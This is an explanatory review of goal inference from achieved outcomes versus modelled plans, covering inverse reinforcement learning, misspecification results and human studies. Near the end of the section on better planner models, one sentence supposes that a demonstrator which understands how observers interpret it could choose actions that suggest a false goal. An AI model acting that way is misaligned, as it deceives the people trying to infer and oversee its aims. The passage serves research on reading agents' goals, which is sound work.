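# Inferring goals from achieved outcomes when the demonstrator's plan is opaque

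## Judging a goal by results instead of actions

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to bring about from evidence of its behaviour. Psychologists study how people do this, and engineers build it into machines meant to learn a task by watching someone perform it. The agent is called the demonstrator, and the person or machine inferring its goal is the observer. Most formal methods infer the goal that would make the demonstrator's actions sensible. The observer therefore needs a model of the demonstrator's plan, meaning how it chooses actions to reach the goal.

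Such a model is hard to get when the demonstrator is much better at the task than the observer. The observer may then see every action but be unable to explain or predict any of them, which makes the plan opaque. Often the observer can still see the outcome, meaning the state of the world when the demonstrator has finished. An outcome that recurs is evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. A related idea in psychology is emulation, in which an animal or a child copies the result of an action without copying the movements.

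### The driver and the chess champion

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a case in which someone can predict the outcome of a process but not the steps that lead to it. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but is confident that it will arrive at the airport. The visitor would predict the same if the friend's house were elsewhere and every turn were different.

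Suppose a weak chess player watches Garry Kasparov play "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. To guess either man's next move, the weak player can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he guesses the same way for both. His belief that Kasparov is the stronger player affects only his prediction about the final position, which is that Kasparov will have won. An enormous number of positions would fit that prediction, but a draw or a loss would refute it.

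Yudkowsky's passenger knows the driver's goal and predicts the result. Goal inference works in the opposite direction, from results to the goal. Suppose a stranger rides with the same driver on forty mornings, from forty different addresses, and arrives at the airport every time. Even without understanding any of the turns, the stranger can conclude that the driver was heading for the airport. Likewise, a spectator who knows how chess pieces move, but not what counts as winning, could watch Kasparov play weak opponents who never resign, and infer his goal from how often the game ends with the opponent's king attacked and unable to escape.

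Inferring a goal from results still requires some assumptions. In Yudkowsky's example, the passenger must assume that the driver wants to get them to their flight, plans well enough, and knows the city well enough. An observer who instead infers the driver's goal from the arrivals must still assume the planning skill and the knowledge, because arrivals would be poor evidence about a driver who got lost half the time. These assumptions are modest, since the passenger can make them without knowing the city.

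### Inference from actions

The established alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, whose terms are used throughout the subject. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate these terms with golf. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, and each shot carries a one-point penalty. A policy assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each available action. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is for the agent. A goal is the simplest kind of reward function, with a high number for states where the goal is met and a small penalty for all others.

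Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the reinforcement learning problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) use Stuart Russell's 1998 definition: find the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Requiring a model of the environment means that the observer must already know how the demonstrator's world works.

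Even then the answer is rarely unique. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the difficulty degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir therefore spread probability over the candidates with Bayes' rule, which for goals reads

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible the observer found the goal beforehand. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if the demonstrator had that goal. To fill it in, the observer needs a theory of how goals produce actions, and the usual theory is Boltzmann rationality:

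P(a | s, g) = exp(β·Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′, g)), with the sum running over all actions a′ available in s.

The value of action a in state s for goal g, written Q(s, a, g), is the total reward expected from taking a and then acting optimally. The probability that the demonstrator picks an action rises exponentially with its value, and β sets how strongly value affects the choice. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, the demonstrator almost always picks the best one.

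Suppose a driver reaches a junction, and the observer thinks the airport and the stadium are equally likely destinations. On the observer's map, the airport is 10 minutes away after a left turn and 12 after a right turn, while the stadium is 14 minutes away after a left turn and 11 after a right turn. Let the value of each turn be minus the remaining minutes, and let β be 0.5. A driver bound for the airport then turns left with probability 0.73, and a driver bound for the stadium turns left with probability 0.18. If the car turns left, the observer's confidence in the airport rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

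Now suppose that the driver is going to the airport and turns right because he or she knows that the road on the left is closed. The observer's map does not show the closure, so the observer gives a right turn a probability of 0.27 if the goal is the airport and 0.82 if it is the stadium. The observer therefore takes the turn as evidence for the stadium, and confidence in the airport falls to 25 per cent. After a second junction like the first, it falls to just below 10 per cent.

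The formula is still the field's working assumption. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms assume the demonstrator is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal under a related criterion, maximum causal entropy. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Boltzmann rationality as the standard model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts with this kind of demonstrator, then allows for one who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or more or less random than the learner assumed. Neither adjustment would help with the closed road, because the error there was in the observer's map and not in the driver's behavior.

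### Missing actions and missing planning models

An observer can infer a goal without data on the demonstrator's actions, or without a model of the demonstrator's planning. The two are easy to confuse, but a method that uses only the final scene can still simulate the demonstrator's planning in full.

Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, built a model that infers a person's goal from the physical traces they leave. The researchers showed 40 participants 23 pictures of a room with no one in it. The room was a seven-by-seven grid with a possible goal in each of three corners, up to three doors, and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged from the crumbs which corner the absent person had been heading for and, when there was more than one door, which door that person had used. To make the same judgments,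 the model generated the paths an efficient walker would take for each pairing of a door with a goal, calculated how likely each path was to leave crumbs on the observed square, and added up the results. Its answers correlated at 0.94 with those of the participants.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) greatly reduces the computation needed for this kind of inference. Its method starts from a snapshot of an agent in mid-journey and traces possible paths backwards, much as graphics software traces light back from a camera. It needs about 10 sampled paths per goal, compared with more than 300,000 for the earlier procedure, but it still uses the Boltzmann rule to assign a probability to each step. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) also works from observed states alone. It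 replaces the Boltzmann rule with a simulated planner that searches a limited distance ahead, acts, and searches again. This is more lifelike, but it still assumes a model of how the agent plans. Methods that recover a reward function from a single state of the world also assume such a model.

The closed-road problem affects all of these methods. Lopez-Brau and colleagues set the noise in their model low, so inefficient paths get negligible probability. If the walker had known of a door that the observer mistook for wall, the crumbs might not have been on any path the model generated for the true goal, and the model would then have given that goal almost no probability.

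Yudkowsky's passenger is in the opposite position, seeing every turn but having no model of how the driver chooses them. The missing model is what protects the inference against a capability gap, the demonstrator's advantage over the observer in planning or in knowledge of how the world works. The passenger can infer that the airport is the goal even if the driver knows ten times as many side streets. If anything, the inference improves, because a better driver arrives more reliably.

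To apply Bayes' rule, both kinds of method need the probability of the end state given the goal. Planning-based inference calculates it by simulating paths and summing over them. Outcome-based inference gets it from a simple assumption about competence, for instance that drivers like this one reach their intended destination nine times out of ten. That assumption can also be wrong, but the observer does not need to be able to drive to make it.

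### The pinball objection

One reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole, and asked whether gravity is therefore a genius. The ball fits the description given so far, since its path is unpredictable and its end is reliable. An observer who relied on that description alone would have to conclude that the ball wanted the hole. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that any system with outputs can be described as having some goal. A rock, for example, can be viewed as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

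One reader replied that the ball would come to rest somewhere else if somebody raised the hole or put a barrier in front of it. Another noted that gravity never lets water flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A third argued that the chances of bouncing left or right at each bumper are enough to derive where the ball ends, but the chances of each of Kasparov's moves don't yield the win unless one also knows that he is trying to win. This is true of the rough chances a weak player could write down, but a complete table of Kasparov's move probabilities in every position would also yield the wins. The argument about barriers is therefore stronger.

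William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that with intelligent agents, "altering the conditions changes the activity displayed, but not the end ...". He contrasted iron filings, which press against a card covering a magnet's poles and never go round it, with Romeo, who climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same place explores until it finds the rim and gets out.

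Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives two signs of a goal-directed agent. It reaches the goal from many starting conditions, and it can usually get around obstacles. The pinball shows the first sign, since it drops into the hole from almost any launch, and only obstacles reveal that it isn't goal-directed. So repeated arrivals from different starting points, like the stranger's on forty mornings, are weaker evidence of a goal than they seem until some of the usual roads have been blocked. The corresponding test in *Discovering Agents* (2022), counterfactual adaptation, is whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the result differently.

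A system can pass this test without being intelligent. James reports that a headless frog with acid on its right knee will wipe it off with its right foot, and will often use its left foot if an experimenter has amputated the right one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point with a thermostat set to 20 °C. Anyone can predict the temperature, even though nobody can predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. An observer who sees varying actions produce a constant result can tell that a control system is operating, even without seeing its mechanism. The test is still suitable for inferring goals, because the observer wants to know where the system is steering, and a thermostat does steer towards 20 °C.

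Constancy is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Another commenter remarked that being 99.9999 per cent sure of an outcome means nothing if the outcome belongs to a class containing 99.9999 per cent of all states. The observer therefore needs some idea of the baseline distribution, the end states to expect if the demonstrator were absent or acted at random. The observer also needs to know the feasible set, the end states the demonstrator could have brought about. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives an example of the errors that can otherwise occur. If a mouse cannot reach any cheese, wandering about gets it as much cheese as anything else it could do, so a definition that compares behaviour with the best available behaviour will count the mouse as a cheese-seeker.

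### What the observer gives up

Without a planning model, an observer loses the ability to identify a goal before the demonstrator reaches it, or when the demonstrator fails. In the experiments of Baker and colleagues, people watched a dot move through a maze and could often tell which of three letters it was heading for after a single step past an obstacle. The program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infers that an agent wanted the blue gem even when the agent has wasted a key and permanently locked itself out. An observer who relies on outcomes has to wait until a demonstration ends, usually needs to see many of them, and would mistake the locked-out agent's final position for its goal.

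The bigger problem with judging a goal by results is that it ignores what the demonstrator did on the way. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to cross a grid to a yellow tile that ended the round. Tiles of three other colours were each either safe or penalized, which made eight possible arrangements. Participants who were simply doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that someone else would learn from watching them made detours over the safe colours, and even looped between them, to show which colours were safe. The end state was the same in all eight arrangements, so an observer who saw only that would learn where to go but not which tiles to avoid.

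An observer who judges by results can learn from a demonstrator far more skilled than the observer, but loses most of the evidence about means and side effects. Means are the actions and intermediate states through which the demonstrator reached the goal, and side effects are the changes it caused that were neither its goal nor a step towards it. Whether the benefit outweighs this loss depends on how large the capability gap is and how much harm a learner could do by reaching the right result in the wrong way.

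## Why models of planning fail on a stronger demonstrator

In the closed-road example, a single gap in the observer's map turned a sensible move into evidence for the wrong destination while the driver was still on the way. Under the standard calculation, the mistake persists even after the car reaches the airport and the observer can see where the strange turns led. This follows from the formula for the probability of a demonstration.

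### How success drops out of the calculation

A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the end state. If the demonstrator has goal g, the probability of the sequence is

P(sequence | g) = P(s₀) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, g) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with the product running over every step t.

The factor P(aₜ | sₜ, g) is the action term, the probability that a demonstrator with goal g chooses action aₜ in state sₜ. Boltzmann rationality is the usual model for this term. The factor P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the transition term, the probability that taking action aₜ in state sₜ leads to state sₜ₊₁. Only the action term depends on the goal, since a left turn leads to the same street whatever the driver wants.

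To compare two goals, A and B, the observer divides one probability by the other. The starting state and the transition terms are the same in both and cancel, which leaves

P(sequence | A) / P(sequence | B) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ, A) / P(aₜ | sₜ, B).

This ratio has no separate term for whether the actions worked, because that depends on the transitions. Success can affect the ratio only through an action the observer already understands, such as a last move the observer recognizes as completing A.

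More elaborate models keep this structure. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models an agent with its own beliefs about the state of the world, and sums over the states that the observer cannot see. Because of the sum, the transition terms no longer cancel exactly, but the goal still appears only in the prior and the action terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues insert a plan between goal and action, so the goal affects the action through the plan. In their model too, the goal has no direct link to the next state of the world.

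The observer's map of the world still affects the action terms, because the observer has to predict where an action leads to work out its value. An error in the map therefore distorts those terms. The arrival at the airport should expose the error, but its term cancels out of the formula. An observer who sees a car drive through what the map shows as a wall has good reason to redraw the map, but the formula allows this only if the map was uncertain from the start.

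### A worked example

Suppose the demonstrator's goal is A, and the observer starts with even odds between A and B. The demonstrator makes three moves unfamiliar to the observer. The observer's planner gives each move a probability of 0.05 if the goal is A and 0.30 if it is B, so each move favours B by 6 to 1. Together they favour B by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1.

The moves end in a state that satisfies A. An observer who looks only at this result needs to know how often a demonstrator like this one reaches that state when the goal is A, say 95% of the time, and when the goal is B, say 10%. The result then favours A by 9.5 to 1. If the demonstrator reaches the same state again, that multiplies the odds by 9.5 again.

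| Episodes seen | Odds from the actions | Odds from the outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 216 to 1 for B | 9.5 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 46,656 to 1 for B | 90 to 1 for A |
| 3 | about 10 million to 1 for B | 857 to 1 for A |

More demonstrations make the planning-based observer more wrong. They average out random noise, but this observer's errors are biased in the same direction every time.

Both columns could come from the same planner. It gives this route a probability of 0.000125 if the goal is A and 0.027 if it is B, which is compatible with demonstrators who want A reaching it 95 per cent of the time by other routes. The outcome-based observer adds up the probabilities of all the routes to A, so it ignores which one the demonstrator took. If the planner is right about routes, this discards good evidence, and B is the better guess. But ignoring the route helps when the demonstrator has found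 a good one that the planner underrates, because it removes the planner's error. Multiplying the two columns together would count the end state twice, because the moves already determine it.

The figures of 0.95 and 0.10 could also be wrong, but they leave a lot of room for error. A result that does not satisfy A has a probability of 0.05 if A is the goal and 0.90 if B is, so each failure favours B by 18 to 1. But confidence in A still grows over many episodes as long as the demonstrator actually reaches A in more than about 56 per cent of them.

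Long plans make the planning-based observer's errors worse, because every step adds another action term. If its planner misjudges each of 100 moves by 5 per cent, always in favour of B, the odds end up at 131 to 1 for B. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers writing about the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts the actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system with the right goal but a slightly wrong model of how the work serves it can easily score lower.

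Steinhardt and Evans also worked through an example in which finishing a task hardly counts as evidence of caring about it. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After she has waited six days, a model that assumes she plans optimally, apart from some random noise, assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes on the ninth day, the model's estimate of how much she cares rises only slightly above its starting point, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise. Alice plans worse than the model assumes, while a stronger demonstrator plans better, but in both cases the model treats finishing the task as just one more action.

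### What the theorems cover

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) determined how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred goal is wrong too, for an observer with unlimited data who sees the demonstrator's complete policy. The observer assumes one rule for turning a reward function into a policy, but the demonstrator follows another. The observer then picks a reward function that would have produced the demonstrator's policy under the assumed rule. The assumption is robust if every reward function picked in this way has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter standard requires the same ranking of all policies.

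An observer who assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator has no protection if that assumption is wrong in any way. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still recovers the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator gives every action some probability and gives the best actions the highest. Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann assumption tolerates only a wrong value of β, the parameter for how strongly value affects choice.

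The theorem covers actions that are best according to an exact calculation in the observer's own model of the world. A weak chess player cannot do that calculation for chess, so the guarantee does not apply to their inferences about a strong player, even though strong players pick the best action more often than anyone. Enough computing power would close this gap in planning but not the gap in knowledge, because Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly every behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality, loses its guarantee if the observer has the wrong transition probabilities or the wrong discount rate, which measures how steeply the demonstrator devalues later rewards.

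An example shows why an error in the transition probabilities matters so much. Suppose the observer thinks an action leads to x or y with equal probability, but the true chance of x is 0.51. If the reward is 1,000 at x and −1,000 at y, the observer calculates that the action is worth zero on average, so the observer cannot distinguish these rewards from no reward at either place. The action is actually worth 20 on average. Larger rewards can make this discrepancy arbitrarily large, however small the error in the probabilities.

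The 2023 paper classified an inferred reward function only as right or wrong, which left open the possibility that a nearly correct map gives nearly correct answers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) closed most of that gap by measuring the distance between reward functions, from 0 when they rank all policies alike to 1 when they rank them in opposite order. Any error in the transition probabilities or the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. If each reward function is pictured as an arrow, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between them, where 180 degrees would mean exact opposites.

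They also proved a harsher result about small deviations in behaviour. If the demonstrator's policy can differ slightly from what the model predicts, then no model in which policies vary continuously with rewards can guarantee a distance even slightly below 1. A demonstrator with a very faint preference for x over y acts almost at random, and so does one with a very faint preference for y over x, so a tiny deviation can make one look like the other. This result matters less here than the one about transition probabilities, because a demonstrator who reliably achieves an outcome is not close to indifferent.

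These theorems describe the worst case over a very large set of reward functions. Skalse and Abate point out in both papers that narrowing the set may remove the counterexamples. Goals are a narrow set, which excludes rewards such as 1,000 for driving on one street and −1,000 for driving on the next. But the observer in the closed-road example had only two candidate goals and still came to favour the wrong one.

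### What the experiments tested

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though their first theorem is as negative as any of these results. Given any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the observer's model, yet whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. They do this by altering the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They consider this too contrived to happen often in practice.

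Their second theorem gives a bound for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the divergence between the demonstrator's real action probabilities and the observer's model of them, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which means roughly that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Where this assumption holds, a better model of the demonstrator lowers the upper bound on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

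They then looked for the same pattern in simulations. In three grid worlds, the demonstrator could head for a goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer square worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer assumed the demonstrator was optimal apart from noise, but the demonstrator actually either underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued distant rewards. The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. These demonstrators misjudged the thrust of their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward was small when the observer's model was nearly right, and grew gradually as the model got worse.

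For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When the observer's model assumed near-optimal piloting, it inferred the wrong location for the landing pad. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers shifted that model towards the imitation policy.

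The demonstrators in these experiments were all worse than the planner the observer assumed, and none knew a trick that the observer did not. The experiments also varied a single unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad, which leaves little room for the confusions that Skalse and Abate exploit. The bound is reassuring only when D is small. In the worked example, a demonstrator who always plays the unfamiliar moves diverges from the observer's model by the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, at every step. This divergence is large, and the theorem allows the error to grow in proportion to it. The optimism of Hong and colleagues is compatible with the worked example because observers can tolerate slightly wrong models, but a large capability gap makes the model very wrong.

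### Better models of the planner

The observer could use a more realistic planner. The best-developed attempt is Sequential Inverse Plan Search, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each a candidate goal with a partial plan for reaching it. When the demonstrator acts, the method extends only the plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation, and gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted what happened. A randomly drawn budget limits each of the simulated demonstrator's searches.

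After seeing three quarters of each demonstration, the method ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of puzzles with keys and gems, 91 per cent of puzzles in which an agent spells words with blocks, and 87 per cent of simulated computer intrusions with 20 possible goals. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann model did so in 33, 56 and 5 per cent, largely because there were too many states for it to handle. A version of it that was given the demonstrations in advance, and so could focus its calculations on the states that would come up, reached 80, 96 and 100 per cent.

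Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested demonstrators that did not match the assumed planner, and some of the results go against this section's argument. In the key-and-gem puzzles, the method assumed a demonstrator who estimates distances as if there were no walls. When the demonstrator instead used true distances through the maze, and so planned better than assumed, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent. With perfectly optimal demonstrators it was 80 per cent. In the block puzzles, optimal demonstrators lowered accuracy from 87 to 80 per cent, while demonstrators with a much cruder way of estimating progress lowered it to 43 per cent. In these tests, demonstrators who planned better than assumed did less harm to accuracy than those who planned worse.

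The likely reason is that the better demonstrators made moves that the assumed planner could also have made. They walked more directly to a gem, as a short-sighted planner sometimes does, in a maze whose walls, doors and keys the observer knew completely. In the terms of the worked example, these moves were more probable under the true goal than under the others. A stronger planner's goal is easy to infer while its moves still look good to a weaker planner. Inference becomes harder when moves look bad until their benefit appears, as with a chess sacrifice that a weak player mistakes for a blunder.

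An observer can simulate a weaker planner more easily than a stronger one. To imitate a weaker planner, it can give its own planner a smaller search budget, more noise or occasional slips. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) took this approach furthest, adding misremembered goals and clumsy execution to Zhi-Xuan's planner. In the key-and-gem puzzles, the model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people. In one puzzle where the agent locked itself out, both people and the model inferred at the moment of the mistake that it wanted the red gem, while a Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red. But no setting for noise or forgetfulness makes a planner better. To simulate a stronger demonstrator, the observer would have to find the stronger plans itself, and if it could do that, there would be no gap in planning.

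Extra time or tools can sometimes close that gap. A weak chess player with a chess engine can look up why the sacrifice works. Such tools need an accurate model of the situation, which exists for chess but rarely for anything else. Alanqary and colleagues likewise assume that agent and observer share one model of the environment. An observer who has seen a strange move succeed can also raise the move's probability under goal A and run the inference again. But the observer is then using the outcome to correct the planner, and so is treating the outcome as more trustworthy. Sequential Inverse Plan Search includes a mild form of this, an optional step that brings back discarded goals close to the latest state, but it still tests those goals against simulated plans before accepting them.

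*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that learns robot tasks from a few demonstrations. Its candidate goals are richer than those in earlier work, since they are short programs that can express subgoals, a required order or limits on positions. But the observer still needs a planner, because the method scores each program by running a planner of limited rationality. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes an approach in which the demonstrator does the extra work. The robot estimates how the observer will interpret its actions and chooses actions that make its goal clear in the observer's model. This suits a capability gap well, because the demonstrator is the stronger party, but it requires a demonstrator that wants its goal known and accurately understands how the observer thinks. A demonstrator with the same understanding and other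 motives could choose actions that suggest a false goal.

### How people judge a better planner

People can also misjudge a goal when they overlook a plan that was available to the demonstrator. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018), a robot's goal is to open either a green or an orange door, and it must first collect three parts to make a key of the right colour. In one case, the robot takes a route that would be a detour if its goal were the orange door, because there is a shorter way to collect the orange parts. A model that considers every possible plan therefore infers that the goal is the green door. People often say orange because they don't think of the shorter route, and the robot's path fits a plan they do think of.

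Nakahashi and Yamada showed 47 adults in Japan nine scenes of an agent partway through gathering parts for an unknown product. The participants rated four candidate products in each scene. A model that weighed all available plans correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings, and a model biased towards easily predicted plans correlated at 0.92. The all-plans model's fit worsened as the number of kinds of parts left to collect increased, but the biased model's fit did not. The researchers had picked scenes on which the models disagreed, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary situations, and some participants reasoned more like the all-plans model. If the agent was efficient, most of the other participants credited it with a goal that suited plans they could predict themselves.

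Nakahashi and Yamada attribute this failure to a difference in rationality between the actor and the observer, and suspect that this difference may always exist. Choosing a plan for a known goal is usually easier than inferring the goal from actions, so an actor may outplan an observer without being any cleverer.

People who can't follow a plan might also decide that there isn't one. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) reports what people inferred while watching robots controlled by reinforcement learning. Most of their remarks about goals concerned completing the task, doing it better or learning about the surroundings, but some observers inferred that the robot had no goal. Those robots were still learning, so the doubt was reasonable, but someone who doesn't know chess could also watch an expert play and infer that the player has no goal.

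A different line of research used a maze with a hidden exit to examine whether people judge someone's intelligence by their plans or their results. *Approximate planning in spatial search* explains that the player sees a room's contents only on reaching a point with a view of it, every unseen tile is equally likely to hide the exit, and the aim is to get out in as few steps as possible. A player who chooses well can therefore take longer to get out than one who chooses badly. *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016) found that people who watched such players fell into two groups. One group gave credit for good decisions even when they turned out badly. The other gave credit for quick exits even when they were accidental, and made neutral judgements until they had seen the result.

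In *Attributed Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on five experiments, Kryven (2018) had people solve mazes and judge others solving them. Most participants could plan one to five decisions ahead. Most also judged others by how efficiently they searched, a tendency that increased with their own planning skill. Less skilled planners were more likely to judge by outcome. *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which participants used both plans and outcomes as evidence, and could judge the planning even when they did not see how the search ended. The weight each person gave to plans and outcomes correlated with a measure of cognitive reflection, the tendency to think past a first answer. Kryven and colleagues conclude that people fall back on the outcome when they lack context or mental resources.

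These studies show that observers who cannot assess a plan shift their attention to what it achieved, much like the approach recommended in the worked example. They do not show that poor planners infer goals from results, because the participants already knew the player's goal and were rating intelligence. Participants who judged by outcome mistook luck for skill, and someone inferring a goal from a single outcome could just as easily mistake an accident for an intention.

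## Which features of the end state count as the outcome

In the worked example, the observer only had to check whether the end state satisfied A. A real end state has many features. When the driver reaches the airport, the passenger is outside departures, the car is in a particular bay, the tank is half full, the radio is on and it is ten past eight. The driver brought about nearly all of this, and the observer has to choose which features to count as the outcome before inferring anything.

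The choice of features limits which goals the observer can infer. If the observer records only the place and time of each arrival, every candidate goal must be about places and times. When two end states match in both, the observer cannot infer a preference between them, even if the demonstrator wanted one and dreaded the other. Further demonstrations do not help, because the observer describes them in the same terms.

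### The knot and the kangaroos

People can miss the right feature even when it is in plain view and anybody could do the task. Willett, Marken and colleagues (*Control blindness*, 2017) showed viewers a 32-second video of two people moving pens on a whiteboard. A figure-of-eight rubber band with a knot in the middle linked the pens, and a small dot marked the centre of the board. Viewers did not hear the instruction that the man on the right had given the volunteer on the left, and had to work out what it was.

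The volunteer's instruction was to keep the knot over the dot. Whenever the man on the right pulled the knot away, the volunteer moved the other pen to bring it back, which drew a line that looked a bit like two kangaroos boxing. Viewers suggested that the volunteer was trying to draw the kangaroos, a horse or a map of Crete, to copy the man, to do the opposite of what he did, or to stop him from drawing something.

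| Study | Viewers new to the video | Guidance about where to look | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (university open days) | 102 | None | 0 |
| 2 (online) | 203 | The description mentioned the knot | 26 (13%) |
| 3 (open day) | 40 | "Watch the knot" | 5 (13%) |
| 3 (open day) | 39 | "Watch the pen" | 4 (10%) |

Most viewers found the true instruction believable when Willett and colleagues revealed it, although it had been hard to think of. In the online study, 68 per cent rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. But listing it among the options may not be enough for viewers to identify it. Willett and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with tracking tasks in which most viewers chose wrongly from a fixed set of answers.

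In the third study, the group told to watch the knot did hardly better than the group watching the pen. Willett and colleagues conclude that the mistake does not come from looking in the wrong place, but the evidence for this is rather weak. The knot group rated how much of the time they watched each feature, from 0 (none) to 10 (all), and averaged 4.8 for the knot and 4.3 for the pen, so they divided their attention almost equally. With about 40 people in each group, the study also had less than an even chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 25 per cent correct. Still, 35 of the 40 people in the knot group did not realize that keeping the knot still was the whole task, so an observer can evidently look at the right feature without considering it as a possible goal.

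One likely reason is that the volunteer was good at the task. A well-controlled knot barely moves, while the pens sweep about and leave a picture on the whiteboard. Anyone who saw only the whiteboard afterwards would have found the picture but no trace of the knot.

Willett and colleagues also built a computer model of the volunteer to show that the picture was a side effect. If v and d are the positions of the volunteer's pen and the other pen, measured from the dot, the model treats the position of the knot as

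k = v + d.

Keeping k at zero requires v = −d, so the volunteer's pen has to trace a mirror image of the other pen's path. The model only corrected the knot's position and had no information about the picture or the other pen, yet its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the volunteer's. This shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the picture. The volunteer could still have been trying to mirror the other pen, because v = −d describes that goal equally well. Willett and colleagues could rule this out because they knew the instruction. An observer who didn't know it could use a band that is stretchier on one side, so that mirroring no longer keeps the knot in place. Control theorists have turned this idea into a formal test.

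The viewers saw only one performance. If the man on the right moved differently each time, ten performances would leave ten different pictures, and only the knot would end up in the same place every time. An observer who recorded the pictures but not the knot's position would find that nothing recurred, and might decide that the volunteer had no goal.

Formal measures are open to the same mistake. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random. They warn that the score can be misleadingly low if the system is strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure. Recording everything does not solve the problem, because if the observer counts the system's own actions as part of the outcome, any system that always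 does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score for the empty goal of doing exactly what it does.

### How narrowly to describe a goal

Even an observer who records the right features must decide which of them the goal includes. Suppose the observer records 20 yes-or-no features of an end state that the demonstrator was happy with. For each feature, the goal might require the value that occurred or might ignore it, so 2²⁰ goals (just over a million) fit this one success. If later successes show that 15 of the features can vary, 32 (2⁵) goals remain.

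Many of these goals are nested, meaning that every end state that satisfies the narrower goal also satisfies the broader one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a tennis player who might want to win a match, win it by a certain margin, or win it within a certain number of minutes. A quick 6–1, 6–2 victory fits all three. Another of its examples is a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or merely secure it for later. In general, the observer has to distinguish a goal described by the propositions p₁ to pₙ from one that also includes pₙ₊₁.

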